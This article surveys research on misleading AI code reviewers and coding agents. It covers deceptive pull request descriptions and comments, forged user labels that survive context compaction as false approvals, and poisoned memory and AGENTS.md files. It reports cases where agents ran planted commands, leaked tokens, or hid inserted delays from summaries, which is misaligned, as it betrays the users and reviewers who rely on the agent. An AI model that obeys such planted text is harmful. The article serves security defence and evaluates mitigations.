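Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false assurances and false alarms do not have similar effects in opposite directions, which suggests that text does more than move a threshold. They gave models notes from a program that analyses C and C++ code, after replacing some true notes with false ones about the same operations. False assurances described a missing check as present, and false alarms described an existing check as missing. The study covered 16,572 audits across eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba,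 Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. Detection rates for some other models fell by as much as 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on patched functions, and deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. The alarm directed the model to a particular operation, where it found the check that the note had said was missing.

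In a follow-up with seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. This gap depends partly on how readily a model flags code, since an alarm can't change the verdict of a model that already flags everything. Still, the models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, so a specific claim can change what a model checks as well as how readily it flags code.

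Liu and Gao also tested defences. Instructions to distrust the notes did not work reliably, and the best instruction failed when they repeated the test on new code. Checking every note against the code in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were false, raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

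### Claims that a reviewer cannot check

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on whole pull requests. The pull requests reversed old security fixes to bring back real vulnerabilities, and described the changes in 15 misleading ways. The agents could search the repository and examine the changes, and their instructions did not mention security. The eight models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, Grok Code Fast, DeepSeek V4-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

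Claims about something outside the repository swayed reviews the most. When a description said that reviewers had already approved the change, or that another program required it, the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests. They did better when the code contradicted the description. For example, GPT-5.4-nano often noticed that a pull request didn't contain the tests its description mentioned.

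Claims about other parts of the repository also swayed the agents, although they could have verified them. Kimi K2.5 approved the removal of a security check after repeating the contributor's claim that the check was redundant. The proxy claim in the invoice project is harder to verify because the repository may contain no information about the company's network.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were much more resistant. Opus explicitly called the submission deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. But the benchmark contains only malicious pull requests, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The results can't show whether a strong agent recognises flaws better or is just less willing to approve changes.

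The selection of pull requests also put two models at a disadvantage in the comparison. To make the test harder, the team kept only pull requests that had fooled Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano in an earlier round, and then included both models in the main test.

### Persuasive templates and hidden metadata

Shahriar and colleagues combined their three cues in the metadata of a simulated pull request (the text and author details that accompany the code). They then retested each model on the flaws it had found without this metadata. LLaMA 3.3 missed 97% of them, GPT-5.2 missed 33% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 16%.

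Some of these misses may be due to chance. The test started with flaws that a model had already found, so any random change in its verdict could only count as a success for the attack. Liu and Gao found in their own data that neutral changes to a prompt flipped about as many verdicts as meaningful ones. Chance could account for much of Claude's 16% rate, but it can't explain a rate of 97%.

Ready-made persuasive text failed to sway real review tools. Alexopoulos and colleagues reversed the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects and submitted the changes to private copies of the projects' review systems. These systems used either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. As a control, they first submitted each change with a plain description. Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes, and CodeRabbit 13 of 16.

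The team then added template claims that an expert had written the code, that the code was correct, or that the change did something other than what it really did. Only one additional change got through, and CodeRabbit rejected it in all five repeat reviews. Some templates backfired, as when Claude Code accepted one change with a plain description but rejected it when the team described it as adding a protection that it removed. In another review, Claude Code commented that security engineers "would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

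These tools could examine the whole repository and its history, including the original fixes. The models in the simulated test saw a single function and had to explain their verdict in ten words or fewer. These differences probably explain part of the gap between the two results.

Refining the deceptive text eventually got 32 of the 33 vulnerabilities past the review tools. The team then hid parts of that text from the reviewer. The table shows how many changes the tools still failed to reject.

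| Text hidden from the reviewer | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Hiding all three restored detection to the level of the clean control. The tools still accepted four changes, the same four they had accepted with a plain description. A bug in CodeRabbit caused three of those acceptances, and CodeRabbit rejected all three changes when the team simulated a fix.

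The study did not test how hiding the text affects honest pull requests. A reviewer that doesn't know the purpose of a change might reject more good code or miss a mistake that the description would have revealed. A project could have one agent review the code alone and another compare the description with the code, but the study did not test this either.

Warning the model about the text is less reliable than hiding it. In the simulated test, a detailed warning cut the share of missed flaws from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models still missed 39% to 88% of flaws, and Claude's miss rate rose from 16% to 25%.

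Pull request text directly affects only one review, while an instruction to skip a file could affect later ones if it is saved in the agent's memory. But a vulnerability the agent approves stays in the project until somebody finds and fixes it.

### The disagreement over code comments

Findings differ on whether comments inside the code can mislead a reviewer. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found no significant effect across 14,012 evaluations. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Chat, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. Each reviewed 100 short programs with and without comments that falsely described the code as safe. Detection changed by at most about five points in either direction.

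By contrast, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report in *ALIBI* that comments tailored to four research detectors overturned more than 90% of the detectors' correct verdicts. The detectors used Qwen3-4B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all small or old by current standards.

The two results are compatible, because the studies differed in both the comments and the models. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to a model's answers. The programs were also easy to review, because most had 15 to 60 lines and standard scanning tools could detect every flaw. When the code had no comments, the commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws, so few were borderline cases for them. The study therefore provides good evidence that simple false comments don't hide obvious flaws from strong models, but little evidence about tailored comments or subtle flaws.

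Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) covers a related task, detecting malicious scripts. The company tested seven unnamed models on 100 scripts. Adding 20 reassuring comments did not reduce detection by any of the three frontier models, but one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%.

The report also warns of a "bypass zone" in which comments make up less than 1% of a file. Average detection there was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for scripts without added comments. This comparison is misleading because the files in this zone are mostly large, and the models handled large files badly anyway. In files over 3 megabytes, they detected only 17.6% of the malicious scripts before Cloudflare added any comments, and 12.3% with 20 comments.

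Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a review, while Thornton advises against it. In Thornton's test, removing comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, but raised GPT-5.2's from about 92% to 96% and Opus 4.6's from 94% to 97%. The test used only 100 programs, so these differences are too small to support a general rule. Wu and Nita-Rotaru got the best protection by removing only the comments that a separate model could not verify from the code, which keeps some useful explanations.

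Thornton had the most success by adding a scanning tool's findings to the prompt, which raised detection to 96.9%. But the scanners could detect every flaw in that test, so the findings were unusually good. Liu and Gao found that correct notes from their analysis program improved accuracy by only about two points on real C and C++ functions. A scanner's findings must also come from a trustworthy source, because a contributor can write a false scan result in a comment.

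## Session summaries that lose the source of a claim

A review agent that reads "the proxy handles certificate checks" in a pull request can trace the sentence to the pull request, because the harness passes it to the model as the result of a tool call. In a long session, compaction replaces most of the original messages with a summary written by a model, and the summary can omit where the sentence came from.

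The summary may attribute the proxy claim to the user. This is worse than leaving out the source, because the agent may consider a security question settled once the user seems to have answered it.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how easily an attacker can cause this false attribution in nine coding harnesses. Dabirsiaghi has a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder and chief technology officer of Pixee, which sells automated fixes for software vulnerabilities. The study's code and raw data are public.

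### Typed and flattened histories

A harness normally stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with its role and text in separate fields. When an agent fetches a web page, the harness puts the page in the text field of a tool message and sets the role itself, so nothing on the page can change the role.

To compact the session, the harness gives this history to a summarising model. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue pass on the messages with their roles intact. Pi, OpenCode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands instead join the messages into one string and mark each with a plain-text label that shows who wrote it.

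These labels are plain text, so a web page can contain them too. If a page includes a line that imitates the user's label, the flattening harnesses copy it into the string unchanged. The summariser then receives the user's words and the attacker's under the same label and cannot reliably tell them apart.

The attack works even if the summariser ignores every instruction in the history. The summariser is meant to record what the user has asked for and allowed, so it can make the mistake by copying the labelled line accurately. The harness then gives the agent the summary as its memory of the session.

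### Nine harnesses and one planted approval

In the main test, Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval in a tool's output. It appeared to come from the user and allowed the agent to run a setup command without asking. Three frontier models summarised the conversation using each harness's own summary prompt and method of passing on the history, with 15 runs per harness in total. Another model judged whether each summary presented the approval as the user's.

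| Harness | How it passes on the history | Summaries that attributed the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pi, OpenCode, Aider | Flattened | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | Flattened | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed | 0 of 15 each |

The rate was therefore 87–100% for the flattening harnesses and 0% for the typed ones. In the control without the planted text, no summary from any harness contained a false approval. A model from a different family checked 18 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them.

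Fifteen runs is a small sample for one harness. If a typed harness made the mistake 10% of the time, a set of 15 runs would still contain no errors about one time in five. But the four typed harnesses together had no errors in 60 runs, so a rate that high across the group is very unlikely.

All the runs used the same planted approval, which imitated a text label. Edelman and colleagues found that models often obey tool output written in the style of a user's message, even when its role marker correctly identifies it as tool output. An attacker who designed text specifically for typed harnesses might therefore succeed against them more often.

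The test was also staged, since Dabirsiaghi wrote the conversation and ran only the parts of each harness that prepare the summary.

### The same words without the label

To find out whether the forged label was responsible, Dabirsiaghi repeated the test on Pi with the same words but no label. The summaries attributed the text to the user in 87% of runs with the label and 6% without it. (In another test, Pi's rate was only 67–69%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a mixture of labelled and unlabelled text would give roughly that result.)

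The 6% figure and the summaries from the typed harnesses both weaken the paper's claim that the loss of provenance "takes effect in every compaction". Those summaries often kept the planted approval but described it as something the agent had read in a document, and some flagged it as a possible injection.

However, 6% is not a general error rate for summaries. Dabirsiaghi also tested Gemini CLI's summary prompt on a flattened history, which the real product doesn't use. The summaries attributed the unlabelled text to the user in 28% of runs without the prompt's rule against injected instructions, and in 3% with it.

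These rates also cover only false attribution to the user. A summary that listed the proxy claim as a fact about the project, with no source, would not count as an error. An agent could still act on that claim, because it is about the network and doesn't depend on the user's permission.

Summaries can also contain false permissions when nobody has attacked the agent. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated office and coding tasks that came with a list of what the agent was allowed to do. False approvals appeared in at least 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. Of 42 false approvals that Chu traced, 21 followed a comment from somebody who had no authority to approve the action, and the summaries left out that lack of authority.

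Agents that continued from such summaries took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, this fell to 7 of 120, and agents with the full history took none. Chu saw the results before deciding to combine these runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A summary can also lose how certain a result was. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes Claude Code summaries that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. An interrupted security scan recorded this way would look like a completed one.

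### From a false record to a decision

To measure the effect on an agent's decisions, Dabirsiaghi used an instruction to leave the project's `auth/` folder alone. The instruction came from the user in some runs and from planted text in others, and was absent in the clean control. A new agent then received the summary and a task that required editing a file in that folder.

In 48 runs per group, the agent planned to avoid the file 98% of the time after a real instruction, 92% after a planted one and 6% after neither. Once in the summary, the planted instruction worked almost as well as a real one.

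The results combine Pi with flattened versions of Codex and Gemini CLI, so two-thirds of the runs don't represent how the real products work. The Codex runs are still informative because Codex's summary format has no field for who said what. The published percentages imply that the agent nevertheless avoided the file in about 14 of the 16 Codex runs with planted text, so an instruction may change what an agent does even when the summary doesn't explicitly attribute it to the wrong source.

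Dabirsiaghi suggests that an attacker could use such an instruction to make a review agent skip a file with a backdoor. The experiment measured plans to edit a file, so this remains untested.

A harness can also mislabel text without summarising it. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on a repository containing a request to start a server with an obvious backdoor. In one run, the agent read the request in a file, examined the server and refused. In another, it passed the task to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the work. Codex presented the task to the subagent as a user message, and the subagent started the server.

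The subagent hadn't seen the main agent read the request in a file, so the "user" label may not have been the only reason it complied. The label did affect Codex's automatic permission reviewer, though, which rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

### Repeated summaries and long sessions

A very long session may go through several compactions, each summarising the previous summary and newer messages. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 conversations five times each. Every planted claim that survived the first compaction was still present after the fifth, and claims that the first summary dropped never returned. In Pi, 67% of the summaries attributed the claim to the user after every round.

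The false record persists because the first compaction discards the tool output that would expose the error. Later summarisers receive only a statement that the user approved something, and nothing in their input suggests that it is false. In practice, the record lasts until the session ends, or longer if the harness copies the summary into persistent memory.

The agent became less likely to act on the false approval as the session grew, even though the approval stayed in the summary. In the test below, the agent received Pi's summary and could run the approved command in a sandbox. The model that wrote the summaries also scored, from 1 to 5, how prominent the approval was in comparable summaries.

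| Length of the session, in tokens | Summary contained the false approval | Agent ran the command | Average prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.0 |
| About 26,000 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.0 |
| About 112,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4.2 |
| About 263,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3.0 |

Dabirsiaghi attributes this to the limited length of a summary. In a short session, the approval may be one of the few things worth recording. In a long session, it is one line among many, and the agent is more likely to investigate the command before running it.

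The agent ran the command in 5 of 5 runs at 26,000 tokens and 2 of 5 at 263,000, whether the approval was real or planted. The decline therefore doesn't show that the agent recognised the forgery. But with only five runs per group, the test could easily miss a moderate difference between real and planted approvals.

With the session length fixed at about 260,000 tokens, the agent ran the command in 4 of 5 runs when an approval appeared near the end. It never ran the command when four copies of the approval were spread across the session, apparently because the summariser treated them as boilerplate. Both results fit the prominence explanation, but the same model wrote the summaries, scored them and acted on them.

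The staged sessions also didn't include the agent examining the command, so Dabirsiaghi tested the complete Pi program in a container, with a scripted user and GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. In six sessions, the agent fetched a setup guide that contained the planted approval, inspected the setup script and refused to run it. After a manual compaction, the user asked what came next, and the agent ran the script in three of the six.

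The same question led to no executions in five sessions with a clean guide. In a sixth clean session, the agent had already run the script before compaction. If the planted approval had no effect, all three executions would fall in the planted group by chance about 12% of the time. The wording of the follow-up message also mattered. A plain "ok" led to no executions in three other sessions, while a more urgent message led to some even with the clean guide. The reported 50% therefore applies to the wording that separated the two groups most clearly.

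In the live sessions, only about half of the summaries attributed the approval to the user, compared with all 15 in the staged test. The other live summaries kept the agent's earlier refusal as a warning against running the script. In one of the successful attacks, compaction reversed a refusal by producing a summary that listed the agent's concerns about the script but added that the user had approved it.

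In a further test, the summariser received both the planted false approval and a detailed refusal by the agent. The approval appeared in the summary in 27 of 30 runs, but the agent ran the command in only one. A written explanation of why a command is unsafe can therefore protect the agent after compaction, if the summary keeps it.

All the executed commands were harmless test programs. In live testing, the agent never ran a command that would steal passwords, even when it cited the false approval as fact. The execution tests used only OpenAI models because Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the malicious conversation in 10 of 18 attempts.

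### When the summary becomes a user message

A typed history preserves the roles while the summariser reads the conversation, but the harness must also choose a role for the finished summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the harness inserted the summary as a user message every time. The code of Gemini CLI and Qwen Code does the same, so three of the four typed harnesses in Dabirsiaghi's study lose the distinction between roles at this step.

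Some harnesses tell the agent that it is reading a summary. Pi, for example, introduces each summary with a sentence that labels it as one, according to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a comparison of compaction methods. But the sentence doesn't identify the source of each claim.

The user role matters most to programs that decide what an agent may do. Fei and colleagues tested Progent, a research tool that reads the latest user message, works out which actions it requires and blocks the rest. After compaction, the latest user message can be the summary, which also contains information from files and web pages.

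In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked it to read a notice. The attacker's notice listed a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's rules, when based on the summary, allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Rules based on the user's own messages never allowed that payment.

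These were banking tasks, and the team had changed Progent to write new rules for every request. Progent normally writes its rules once per session, which protects them from later summaries but often stops the agent from completing later requests.

The notice contained no instruction and no forged label. Frontier summarisers flagged 219 of the 220 injected instructions that they kept, but they usually recorded false data without a warning. Fei and colleagues prove that any system that sees only the text faces a limit here:

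acceptance rate for real records − acceptance rate for forged records ≤ distance between real and forged texts

The distance is 0 if real and forged records have exactly the same wording and format, and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who imitates real records closely brings the distance near 0, so the system must accept both kinds or reject both. For example, an honest contributor and an attacker could write the proxy claim in the same sentence. To tell them apart, an agent needs information from outside the text, such as who wrote it or how the network is configured.

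According to Fei and colleagues, a Codex user reported in August 2026 that a summary had misrecorded the agent's plan as the user's authorisation. Since 15 October, Codex's permission reviewer has treated summaries as the assistant's words. The team tested this change by editing saved summaries to include a false request from the user. The reviewer approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 cases before the change and in none afterwards.

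### Warnings, checks and escaped labels

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the summary prompt, but forged labels often still worked. When Dabirsiaghi applied Gemini CLI's rule against injected instructions to a flattened history, false attribution fell from 53% to 46% with a Claude model, from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model and from 86% to 60% with a Zhipu AI model. A summariser can follow the rule and still record the planted line, because the forged label marks that line as the user's.

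Better wording helped more with accidental errors. Chu's agents sometimes invented restrictions in their summaries after reading a system prompt that said "Some actions need approval." A replacement sentence said that only the rules or the user's request could require approval. In a test on new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% with the new wording.

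Dabirsiaghi's second remedy is a program that checks the finished summary against the real user messages, which the harness still has in typed form. For each claim that the summary attributes to the user, the program compares the wording with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the wording is closer to the untrusted text, the program marks the claim as unattributed.

At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate claims. A stricter setting caught 82% but relabelled 9%. Requiring an exact match with a user message caught nearly all the false attributions but relabelled 72–100% of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase the user's messages.

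The 2% figure comes from 324 claims in only four clean sessions, and Dabirsiaghi did not test attacks designed to evade the check. An attacker who guessed how the user would phrase a request could probably get past the check. The relabelled claim also stays in the summary, and the Codex runs with the `auth/` folder suggest that an agent may follow such a claim even when it has no named source. The check may therefore prevent less harm than the 77% figure suggests.

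Escaping the labels would address the flaw more directly. Before flattening the history, the harness would alter any characters in a tool's output that could be mistaken for one of its own labels. The code change is small, and Dabirsiaghi expects it to reduce false attribution to the rate for unlabelled text, which was 6% in Pi, but the study didn't test escaped text. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who wrote a passage largely by its style, so a summariser might still attribute an escaped line to the user. Passing on typed messages, as four of the harnesses already do, avoids the labels altogether.

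Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the maintainers of all five flattening harnesses before publication. None appears to have replied publicly by early December 2026. The earlier change to Codex addressed a different problem, the role of the finished summary.

Fei and colleagues propose keeping the user's messages word for word. The program that grants permissions would receive only these messages, while the agent continues to work from the summary. Each message carries a cryptographic tag so that the program can detect forged, missing or reordered messages. In 40 simulated sessions with planted instructions, no attack succeeded while the agent was reading the summary.

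This protects the permissions but leaves false claims in the agent's memory. In the invoice project, the user has asked the agent to write connection code, so the permission program would have to let the agent edit the file containing that code. If the summary contained the proxy claim, the agent could still turn off the certificate check in that file.

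## Memory and instruction files altered by outsiders

An attacker who wants a false claim to outlast the session can trick the agent into saving it, or can edit a memory or instruction file directly. Claude Code keeps its notes in the user's home folder, so any program running with the user's permissions can rewrite them without involving the model.

### How an installed package changed Claude Code's advice

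In 2026 two researchers at Cisco, Idan Habler and Amy Chang, published an attack that used this weakness to make Claude Code give insecure advice. It began with an ordinary request to set up a repository. Claude Code noticed that the project needed packages from npm, JavaScript's main package registry, and offered to install them. The user approved, and a package's installation script made three changes outside the project:

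- It overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine.
- It added a hook to the user's global settings. Claude Code runs this type of hook before each prompt and adds its output to the model's context.
- It changed the terminal's startup settings so that Claude Code would load its memory even if the user had turned that feature off.

In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code copied the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt. The system prompt outranks other text because it normally comes from the company that built or runs the product. The planted notes presented insecure practices as requirements of the project's architecture, and nothing in the prompt showed that an installation script had written them.

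The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude Code did so each time. Cisco takes this to confirm that memory has system-level authority. The result is weak evidence for that, because a model would probably follow the same request in an ordinary user message.

The more serious test was a question about where to store an API key, which is a password that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. Cisco would expect an unpoisoned assistant to suggest a secrets manager, an environment variable or a settings file kept out of version control. The poisoned agent recommended putting the key in a source file that goes into the repository, where anyone with access to the code could read it. It advised against the safer options, offered to create the insecure files and gave no warning.

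Cisco doesn't report a control run without the altered files or say how many times it ran the attack. The missing control matters little, because Claude is very unlikely to argue against environment variables unprompted. But one example can't show how often the attack works. The script changed both the memory files and a hook that feeds text to the model, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the system prompt contributed. Cisco could have tested this by placing the same notes in a user message and comparing the answers.

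### The change in version 2.1.50

According to Cisco, Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. Anthropic's public release notes for that version, from February 2026, don't mention the change.

Anthropic's later documentation describes memory as "context, not enforced configuration" and says that the contents of CLAUDE.md reach the model as a user message. It doesn't specify the message role of the agent's own notes. Unofficial documentation hosted by Mintlify places those notes in the system prompt. This conflicts with Cisco's account unless the unofficial documentation describes an older version.

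Moving the notes from the system prompt to a user message makes them less authoritative, but Claude Code still loads them at the start of every conversation. A script can still rewrite them, and the change Cisco describes doesn't affect the hook. The move may also offer little protection, because coding agents are built to do what their users ask. Cisco doesn't report repeating the API-key test on the new version.

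Anthropic also told Cisco that it considers the user account fully trusted, so scripts running under that account are allowed by design to change settings and memories. It added that the attack requires an untrusted repository, and that users are responsible for vetting their dependencies.

The point about the user account is standard in computer security, since most programs can't defend their files against other programs with the same permissions. The point about vetting is harder to accept, because Claude Code itself proposed the installation. A developer who approves a routine command may know no more about the package than the agent does, and agents in the setup tests often installed packages from untrusted servers without a warning.

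A similar dispute concerns the approval that a harness requests when a user first opens a project. In Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Antunovic reports that this approval carries over to every later session in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and that all three companies closed the researchers' report without a fix. Anthropic and OpenAI classed it as informational, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". The companies can reasonably argue that users would stop reading a question that appeared in every session, but a harness could ask again only when the project's configuration has changed since the user approved it.

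### What an attacker gains if they can already run code

Based on Anthropic's position, one objection to the Cisco research is that an attacker who can run a script on a developer's computer can already steal passwords and change source code, so altering a memory file seems to add little.

OpenAI reached this conclusion about an attack on Codex described in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. NVIDIA's security team wrote a malicious Go library. When the library detected that it was running inside Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file telling the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention it. The developer had asked only for a different greeting. Codex added the delay, along with a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary left it out.

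NVIDIA reported the attack in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

The example partly supports OpenAI. The library was already part of the program, so it could have caused the delay itself. The planted file also told Codex to ignore the developer's request, and the finished program still contained the old greeting, which the developer would probably have noticed.

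However, the library ran in an isolated environment where the agent had no internet access. The library redirected the agent and so got its own change into a pull request that would leave that environment. If a reviewer accepted the pull request, the delay would remain in the project even after somebody removed the library.

Cisco's attack has a similar advantage, because uninstalling the package doesn't restore the memory files. Ordinary malware can also leave something behind, but it's usually a program, which security software is designed to find. A note that API keys belong in a source file contains no malicious code. Cisco and NVIDIA didn't test whether a normal clean-up would miss such text, so this benefit to the attacker is plausible but unmeasured.

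Altered memory can also affect many projects at once without an obvious trace. If a script edited the source code of every project, version control could show the changes. Claude Code's memory files are outside the repositories, so the projects' version control doesn't show edits to them, and any resulting insecure code appears later, as part of work the developer requested.

The effect on colleagues is less direct than Cisco suggests. Its post warns that insecure practices could spread to team members who use the same tools, but Anthropic's documentation says the agent's notes stay on one machine. The bad advice would have to enter the shared code or a shared instruction file to reach a colleague. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler says one poisoned memory could spread through a whole system to other users and background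 agents. This may be true of products with shared memory, but the Claude Code demonstration didn't show it.

The planted notes can also influence decisions about systems the attacker can't reach. Suppose malware on a developer's laptop can't access the company's invoice server, but it plants a false project rule that leads the agent to write code without certificate checks. If the company later runs that code on the server, the attacker has created a weakness there. The rule also gives the developer an explanation for the missing checks, which a direct edit to the code would not.

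The objection is therefore strong when an attacker wants something already on the infected machine, and weaker when the target is code the developer has not yet written.

### Malware that changes agent settings

Real campaigns have mostly pursued the simpler goal of theft, which doesn't require changing an agent's security judgement. The TrapDoor campaign, which began on 22 May 2026, spread more than 34 malicious packages through the main registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Socket found that the packages were designed to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets from developers.

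Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through package registries, alters agents' files. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) analyses the worm and a variant called Miasma. Both search the developer's home folder for the settings of AI coding tools and use two methods to run the malware again.

For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the worm adds a hook that runs a command at the start of every session. It keeps the developer's existing hooks, so everything else still works. The malware then steals credentials and spreads to every GitHub repository that the developer's access token can reach. The harness runs the hook's command regardless of what the model would decide, so the attack doesn't change the model's security judgements.

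For Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, the worm instead plants text in the guidance files these tools load, instructing the model to run the malware without informing the user. This works only if the model treats the command as acceptable and the harness lets it run. Tenable writes that models will act on these files without asking the user, but it gives no success rate. The rate may also differ between harnesses, as it did in the setup tests.

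The worm also contains text meant to stop AI systems from inspecting it. In one malicious Python package, Tenable found requests for information about weapons of mass destruction in a comment around the code. An AI scanner might refuse to process such text and never reach a verdict on the package. Tenable advises treating a refusal as suspicious and sending the file to another type of scanner. In its post, Tenable doesn't report how many scanners refused.

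Tenable, which sells security products, based this account on the worm's code. The code shows what the attackers intended and what the malware can do, but the post gives no count of the machines or repositories with altered settings.

Other attacks have used the editor around the agent. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file in a Cursor project folder. When users opened the project, the file led them to download and run outside code. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days. A human analyst confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* (Trent, 2026) describes an altered Claude Code extension that Cursor's marketplace offered for about 11 hours in October 2026. At most 5,000 users installed it. The extension gave the attacker remote access to the computer as soon as the editor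 loaded it, so the attacker didn't need to persuade a model.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The objection about code execution doesn't apply if an attacker can plant an instruction file without running a program. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports a possible case. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, and its software had stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the user had started the session.

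Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. A section near the end described the installation as routine tool setup. It told Codex to add an entry to its global settings and to start a second Codex session without permission checks or a sandbox. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, points out that the new entry would load in every later Codex session on the machine, even in other folders.

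Forever Security stopped the installation before any code ran, and nobody knows how the file reached the folder. Its researchers suspect a web page, because a browser can save a file to Downloads without asking and the page can choose the file's name and contents. They built a page that did this, and according to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried it and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. The test shows that the method works, but not that anyone used it against the customer.

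The company then tested the attack in an isolated virtual machine. In most runs, the team replaced the malware with a harmless command that opened a calculator, and it ran the real package once. Codex followed the attacker's file and ran the harmless command or the real malware in more than 90% of attempts.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own file, which presented a server they controlled as the company's internal gateway to the model. In about half of the tests, Claude Code changed its settings and sent the user's login token to that server. Forever Security concludes that Claude was harder to fool, but the two files contained instructions for different actions, so the rates aren't fairly comparable.

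These results involve security judgements. The agents accepted a malicious package, an unknown server and, in Codex's case, a session without safeguards because the files described them as normal parts of the work. The customer's agent made the same mistake outside the laboratory, at least as far as trying to install the package. It is less clear what the package would have done, because David writes that the campaign behind it targets Windows, whereas the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation.

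Forever Security's claims about exposure are also uncertain. It says in one place that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants at all. Both figures are shares of companies, so a large company may count because of one employee.

The table separates what researchers found in real attacks from what they only demonstrated.

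| Case | Found in a real attack | Only demonstrated | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's attack on Claude Code | Nothing | Rewritten memory in every project | Advice about storing a key |
| NVIDIA's attack on Codex | Nothing | A library that writes AGENTS.md | Code and the summary of it |
| TrapDoor | Packages built to steal credentials | Not applicable | No change of judgement needed |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma | Malware that adds hooks and written instructions | Not applicable | Hooks run commands directly; written instructions need the model to comply |
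| Forever Security's case | A planted file and a blocked installation | Delivery by web page, completed attacks on Codex and Claude Code | Trust in a package, a server and unsafe settings |

So far, only Cisco's demonstration, and none of the real attacks, has shown an agent giving a developer bad security advice over many sessions.

Forever Security is too pessimistic when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as intended. Operating systems can mark files that came from the web, and they use these marks to warn users before running downloaded programs. A harness could check for the same mark and ask before loading an instruction file, or refuse to load guidance from the Downloads folder.

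David advises users never to start an agent in Downloads, which would have prevented the customer's case. But Claude Code also loads CLAUDE.md files from the folders above the one where it starts, so a file planted in Downloads would still affect a project unpacked into a subfolder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when it finds no CLAUDE.md. An attacker can therefore use one file name for both Codex and Claude Code.

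### OWASP's category and its demands on developers

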